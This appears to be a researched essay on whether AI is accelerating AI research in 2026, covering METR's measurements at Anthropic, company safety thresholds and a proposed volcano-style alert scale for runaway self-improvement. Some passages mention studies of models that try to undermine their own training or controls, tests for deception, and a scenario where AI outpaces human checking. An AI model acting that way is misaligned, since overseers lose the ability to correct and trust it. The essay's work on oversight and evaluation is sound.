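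In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day to run agents, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that there were 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday.

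Although these figures are good evidence that AI does more of the work, they only weakly suggest that research goes faster, because a day an agent spends on a useless experiment still counts as a day's work. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these figures, since research has many potential bottlenecks, and people there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

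### Do programmers know how much faster they are?

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a controlled trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers felt that it had made them faster.

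METR (2026) followed this up in February and found a speed-up instead of a slowdown. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the speed-up at between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

AI companies' own staff give much higher figures. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees estimated their speed-up at about four times on average. By November they were informally reporting about twelve times, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra of METR.

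There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. In February, Anthropic cited an earlier one as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

But the trials don't show that Anthropic's staff are wrong. The staff have newer models, including unreleased ones, and far more computing power than the developers METR studied. The trend in their answers may also be more informative than the answers. If people always exaggerate by the same factor, the rise from four to twelve is real even though both numbers are too high. This assumes that the two figures measure the same thing and that enthusiasm has not grown as the models improved.

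### Tasks that take people a day

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. The models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones, so METR fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

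The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

The growth rate of the time horizons seems reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

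A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger one. This means some of the early growth in time horizons was easier to achieve than it appeared.

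Testers can also miss an acceleration because their tests have become too easy. Once a model solves nearly every task, they cannot tell how much harder a task it could manage. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks partly for this reason.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for whether AI can speed up its own development because research depends on choosing what to try next, and companies find it harder to train a model on choices whose results take months to appear.

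*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths implied by METR's chart were 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those seen at Google. A large gap is believable because real research is messier than a benchmark, but its exact size is less believable because Naam had to estimate the benchmark figures from the models' scores on other tests.

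Even a perfectly measured time horizon would show only how capable the models are. It could keep doubling every few months because companies buy more computing power or find better training methods, with no help from AI.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that research is going faster comes from a single company. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, interviewing about 15 employees and seeing data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying the information could help its competitors.

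The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is also that progress is about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

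The estimate depends on how one analyzes the data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores are probably the better guide.

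A near-doubling has also happened before. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its answers succeed. AI could do very little research at the time, so a new training method alone can produce a jump of this size. The evidence for both jumps also comes largely from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI examined four measures in 2026, and the three that had sped up mainly covered programming and mathematics.

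More computing power is another possible cause. After Anthropic's Mythos model jumped ahead of the trend in spring 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump might be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. A company can't repeat such a jump every few months. METR's team has since become confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, which answers much of this concern. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a single jump, but the newer internal ones suggest that the faster pace has continued.

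### How much of the doubling is due to AI?

METR's team tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. They think other causes mattered more in late 2025. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project turns this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, which is what one gets by splitting the doubling multiplicatively:

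2^0.8 = 1.74

The remaining causes then contribute a factor of 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. This calculation depends on METR's two estimates, so it is not a second measurement. But it shows how unexpected those estimates were, because less than three months earlier even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4 percent.

To double the overall pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Better software accounts for only part of progress, and the rest comes from bigger training runs, so Cotra estimates software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labor, and researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra's best guess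 is about ten times as fast, because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up.

That is close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff report, which Cotra finds encouraging. But the calculation holds computing power for experiments to its old growth rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this. METR ruled out the computing power that goes into training, but a company with faster researchers has every reason to buy more for their experiments too. Tadepalli uses this formula:

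software progress = labor^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

If only labor grows, it has to increase 3.5-fold to double progress. If both grow together, each only has to double, and labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Multiplying that share by METR's 80 percent attributes about 44 percent of the acceleration to AI, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion of less than half.

Extra computing power is the best of the rival explanations, but the acceleration is real either way. If Anthropic bought that computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause. Whether the acceleration comes from AI agents or computing power matters most for what happens next, because a company can run more copies of an agent much faster than it can build another data center.

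### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, that labor adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. He sees strong evidence for the first step, because moderate gains in capability have recently brought large gains in labor. The second step is much less certain. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power, which counts against the view that experiments are already holding research back, though they could later.

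METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't check it. For now, the public evidence supports the claim that AI is doing more of the research, and fairly strongly suggests that research at one company is going faster. The claim that the speed-up will sustain itself still depends mostly on models of how research works.

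Every forecaster in the AI Futures Project's update now expects that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down. One of their methods assumes that recent progress continues without speeding up, and it still gives a date before the end of 2027. AI could therefore automate most research soon even if the feedback loop turns out to be weak.

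### The companies' own thresholds

The leading companies have written policies that list levels of AI research ability and what the company will do at each. The companies revise these policies often. The levels below come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company and level | Definition | Response |
|---|---|---|
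| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | AI use has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Security against theft of the model, at level 3 of a five-level scale |
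| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" at Google that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Security at level 4 |

OpenAI's research intern sounds close to the High level, but it is a company goal, and reaching it does not trigger any safeguards. The Critical level seems further off. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and METR estimates that even at Anthropic the pace of progress is about double, not five times. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so two people could disagree about whether a measured speed-up of 1.4 counts.

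Cotra summarizes how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, defines AI having "dramatically accelerated" progress. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

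In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version expressed less certainty. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

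In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimate supports that reading, because its comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, was already one of fast progress. But the estimate's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below 2, and if AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the second condition is also disputable. The word "plausible" makes that condition fairly easy to meet, so Anthropic would have trouble justifying a long wait before declaring that it has reached the threshold.

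A declaration would have had more force under Anthropic's earlier policy. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It still publishes risk reports and lets METR review them. Crossing the threshold would therefore put more pressure on the company to justify itself, but would not automatically require it to stop.

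## Would volcano-style alert levels work for AI self-acceleration?

An alert scale for AI self-acceleration could help, though probably less than such scales have helped at volcanoes. Companies, governments and the public could use it to describe ambiguous signs in the same terms and agree beforehand on what to do at each stage. But nobody could guarantee a warning before the most dangerous stage. AI companies also could not credibly set the level, because they create the hazard and hold most of the measurements.

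The comparison below between volcanic alert levels and AI self-acceleration seems to be the first published. The closest existing work draws on other fields. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system, such as hidden errors or computing resources acquired without permission. CFG, a European think tank, looks for lessons in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, where government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable.

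### What AI companies could borrow

American volcano observatories describe a volcano's state and leave closures to other officials. AI companies' own thresholds combine the description with the response, so a company that declares it has reached one may have to tighten security or stop work. That gives it a reason to prefer the lower reading. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly put its speed-up below two, although its private estimate was only just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A company would have less reason to argue over such a line if crossing it had no automatic consequences. Some temptation would remain, since American volcanologists also think about how their alerts affect ski races and hotels. It would help more if one body set the level and another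 chose the response.

The Pinatubo team could not tell from earthquakes alone whether magma was rising, so they also needed gas readings. An AI scale should likewise require several independent signs. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that AI is speeding up research, and two new signs are each three times as likely if it is as if it isn't. Together they raise the chance to 75 percent if they are independent, but only to 50 percent if the second just repeats the first.

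Much of the AI evidence overlaps in this way. Time horizons and the Epoch index both rely mainly on tasks with clear answers, while staff surveys and counts of code both come from inside the companies. Controlled trials and outside judgments of open-ended research would each add a different kind of evidence.

A company could withhold its newest model from randomly chosen research teams for a month and compare their progress with that of the other teams. If every team kept the same computing power, this would isolate the effect of AI much better than a survey does. Volcanologists can't run this kind of experiment because they can't remove the magma to see whether the earthquakes stop.

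The level definitions should leave out dates. People around Pinatubo read "eruption possible within 2 weeks" as a promise, and the public would probably read "full automation possible within a year" the same way. Forecasters can publish dates separately, with probabilities, and revise them without changing the level.

A waiting period before lowering the alert level would also work for AI, but it would have to be longer than at most volcanoes. New models arrive months apart, so one quarter without warning signs is weak evidence that acceleration has slowed. A lull in public releases may also be misleading, because companies use their newest models internally first. For example, Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, but the pause doesn't indicate how fast its unreleased models are improving. A sensible rule would be to lower the level only after six months without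 warning signs and after assessors have tested at least one new internal model.

### Thresholds without a past runaway

AI has never gone through runaway self-acceleration, so nobody knows which readings would precede it. When Japanese officials don't know which readings would precede an eruption, they borrow criteria from a similar volcano or use the worst unrest on record. AI has no similar case to borrow from, but its past rate of progress is on record. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes measuring AI progress, working out a baseline trend and then checking whether a new model departs from it. Volcanologists do much the same when they compare unrest with a volcano's background activity.

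The result depends heavily on the baseline. METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic uses a baseline that starts in March 2024, just before the earlier near-doubling that Epoch AI found. Multiplying the two figures puts Anthropic's pace at three to four times the older trend. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different versions of the index, but it shows that the choice of baseline could move the alert by a whole level. Companies often leave this choice open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind only 10 percent for defining its thresholds in numbers, and listed "historical rates" among the phrases the company should specify.

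A break in the trend also shows only that progress is faster, not that it is dangerous. Without past cases to guide the upper levels, the best substitute is to set them by how long the response takes. If governments need three months to prepare a halt, the level that starts those preparations has to come at least three months before they might need the halt. This still relies on a guess about how fast AI progress could accelerate, and nobody can test that guess against a past case.

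### A pause changes the hazard

A pause in AI research could stop the acceleration, whereas an evacuation doesn't affect the volcano. This makes a warning more valuable for AI, because forecasters don't have to predict when a runaway would happen if the response can prevent it.

It also makes the warnings much harder to grade. If companies pause at a high level and no runaway follows, nobody could tell whether the pause prevented one or none was coming. Takagi and Yamasato sorted Japan's volcano alerts into hits and false alarms, but nobody could do that here, and critics could call every success a false alarm. A partial remedy is to copy the forecasters at Axial Seamount, who seal their predictions in advance. Assessors could record how fast they expect research to go with and without a new model, then check those predictions whenever a company withholds the model from some of its teams.

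Timing matters too, because a pause helps only if researchers can use the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the models available when a pause was proposed in 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have revealed little about those dangers. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If companies kept buying chips during a pause, progress might jump when it ended, so the terms would also have to cover computing power.

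### Rivals and a short last stage

An AI company that pauses may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, a competitive risk that families evacuating from a volcano don't face. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days, and links the difference to competition and investor pressure.

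Rival airlines all avoid ash because flying into it wrecks their own aircraft. An AI company that races ahead spreads the risk over everyone, so voluntary action is less likely to work for AI. A shared scale would at least let a company promise to stop at Level 4 if an outside body set the level and its rivals accepted the same rule. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate first and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states afterward. He concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. That support is uncertain in the United States. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled but could move after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

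The last stage may also be too short to act in, as it was at Rabaul in 1994. Governments facing runaway self-acceleration might also have to negotiate with each other. The best answer is to decide the final response at a lower alert level, so that people only have to carry it out at Level 4.

A compulsory wait between models could lengthen the last stage. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each new model and needs the previous one's help from the start. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 16 percent longer. If AI cuts the building time to seven days, the same wait triples the cycle, from 7 days to 21. The rule therefore slows progress only slightly at today's pace and most in a runaway, when people most need the time. It works only if the company can't get around it by making many small upgrades to an old model without calling any of them new.

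### An illustrative five-level scale

The table below follows the form of Pinatubo's first scale. It is an illustration, and no company or government uses it. "Trend" means a company's pace of improvement over an earlier period that assessors chose in advance.

| Level | Signs | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | AI helps with isolated tasks, and progress follows the trend | AI has no measurable effect on the pace of AI research |
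| 1 | AI does a growing share of research work, but evidence of faster progress is weak | Research may be going faster; AI, computing power or new methods could be the cause |
| 2 | At least two independent signs of progress above the trend | AI is probably speeding up research, though the effect may level off |
| 3 | Progress at about twice the trend for six months, with good evidence that AI is the main cause | AI is speeding up its own development and could speed it up further |
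| 4 | AI does most research with little human direction, and each new model arrives sooner than the last | The speed-up may be sustaining itself, and human oversight may fall behind |
| 5 | AI builds its successors faster than people can check them | Runaway self-acceleration in progress |

Assessors would give each company its own level and could skip levels when raising it. A company that lets no outsider measure its research would be "unassigned", like an American volcano without instruments, because nobody could confirm that nothing is happening. Level 5 requires that people can no longer keep up, which is a stricter condition than AI building a successor. A broader definition could force assessors to declare Level 5 for something harmless, as PHIVOLCS had to in 1992.

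Governments and companies would agree on the responses in a separate document. Under the cost-loss rule, the least burdensome steps would come first. Companies might report their research speed at Level 1 and let in outside assessors at Level 2. At Level 3 they would observe waiting periods and rehearse a halt, and at Level 4 they would stop using new models for AI research. By Level 5 it may be too late for any response to work, so no plan should rely on acting then.

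### Two readings of late 2026

Anthropic in late 2026 belongs at Level 2 or Level 3, and careful readers could defend either.

The case for Level 3 rests on METR's central estimates, in which the pace is about double for a year and AI causes most of the current acceleration. A reader could instead choose Level 2 based on the low end of METR's range, or on Tadepalli's argument that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration and so is not the main cause.

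Both readers would choose Level 2 if Level 3 were reworded to require AI alone to double the pace. The AI Futures Project's method gives a speed-up due to AI of 1.74 times on METR's figures, and the 44 percent share that follows from Tadepalli's formula gives 2^0.44 = 1.36 times.

Full access to the data might not settle the matter either. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. People can also agree on a conclusion for different reasons. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it judged the evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests. Assessors should therefore publish their reasons with every level.

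Level 3 seems the better choice for now. Its responses are waiting periods and rehearsals, which do little harm if the level turns out to be too high. Level 4 would be premature, since Amodei says models can't yet build their successors without human intervention, though he thinks they could soon. OpenAI's figures on its agents justify at least Level 1. Most other developers would have no assigned level.

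### Assessors inside the companies

Volcano observatories can usually put their own instruments on the mountain, but AI assessors need the company's permission to take measurements. They can lose that permission, as scientists lost permission to land on Whakaari.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic began giving METR this access the next month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no shares in the company. The access let METR report on Anthropic's research speed, which nobody outside the company could have estimated from public models alone. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the report, but METR could say publicly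 that Anthropic had done so.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of the projects concern how the models behave, not how fast research is going:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or controls, or those of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
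- Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

This work is valuable, but an alert scale for self-acceleration would also need someone to measure the pace of research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

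Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few people, its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The lack of independent authority is the most serious problem. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic twice in 2026, so its social ties have not kept it quiet, but it can't make the company do anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings no weight in their decisions. A law could guarantee assessors access and let a public body set the alert level from their findings. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants American legislation to include five elements, among them embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improvement.

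GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. Quarterly reports would be too slow by themselves. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by almost 80 percent between quarterly reports. Assessors would need to be able to phone officials the same day, as American volcanologists do, and write the report afterward.

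### A trigger that outsiders can check

Another proposal, from the online post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, is to halt when a single public measurement, METR's time horizon, reaches two months, with an independent body making the judgment. The post objects that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has reached its Critical level, and that the level comes too late. If progress ran at five times the normal pace for seven months, the company would make almost three years of progress before it had to stop.

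Outsiders could check such a trigger, but it might not come any earlier. At 167 working hours a month, two months is 334 hours, about 12 times the 27 hours that the best public models now reach. At METR's doubling time, public models would get there in about 13 months, around the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers during 2027, so the halt could come after the event it is meant to prevent. A company's internal models would also reach the two-month threshold before its public ones. A time horizon would work better as one of several signs, with a lower threshold.

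### Halt, escalate or wait for clearer signs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a halt before the signs are clear. The book's *Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not first make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it. Any earlier disaster would come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies might demand permission to build defensive AI even faster.

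*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also predicts that people will ignore early warnings. It gives the example of OceanGate, which took passengers to the deep sea in a submersible and fired an employee who insisted on having the hull scanned for flaws. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang and instruments recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull, but nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. The submersible imploded the next year. The example shows that people can miss a clear signal, but not how often they do, and at Pinatubo most people heeded one.

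Their stronger argument is that a fast runaway might resemble a phreatic eruption, which can kill people at the crater before anyone raises the alert level. The only sure protection from such an eruption is to stay away from the crater. With everyone's life at stake, the cost-loss rule could justify a halt even if the probability of a runaway were low. But that calculation assumes that a halt would work worldwide and that the danger would not return when the halt ended.

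Amodei is the most prominent advocate of escalating by stages. He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. But he thinks companies must slow down. Besides the 14-day wait, Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready. It used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also fits this approach, since it recommends that governments get a clearer view of automated research now and develop ways to constrain it.

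The obvious weakness is that a company chooses its own stages and bears the burden of each one. Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and argues that the company pushes others to race by racing itself. Anthropic adopted 14 days when its own chief executive had recommended at least 60, which supports the criticism.

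Others oppose restricting research when the signs are ambiguous. President Donald Trump has dismissed calls for AI regulation, though his White House got companies to pledge to work with outside evaluators. A commentary in Lawfare urges legislators to be humble about what they know, and notes that startups doubt that exemptions for small companies spare them the burden of regulation. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that Anthropic was calling for brakes in a race in which it was a front-runner. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

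This position was more convincing in the spring of 2026, when the jump in capabilities could still have been a fluke. The best remaining argument for it is that restrictions are sure to do some harm, such as delaying medical treatments, and that officials find them hard to lift, as on Guadeloupe. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before a long halt, but not to refuse measurements and outside assessors, which restrict very little research.

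Which position is right depends a good deal on how quickly companies could stop. If they could all stop within days, waiting for Level 4 would be reasonable. If a stop would take months of negotiation, it would have to begin at Level 3, and Yudkowsky and Soares would be close to right about the timing. Companies could find out how long a stop takes by rehearsing one. Several of them could stop using their newest models for research in the same week, with assessors checking that they had. They should rehearse early, because at Pinatubo events overtook the planned test of emergency communications.
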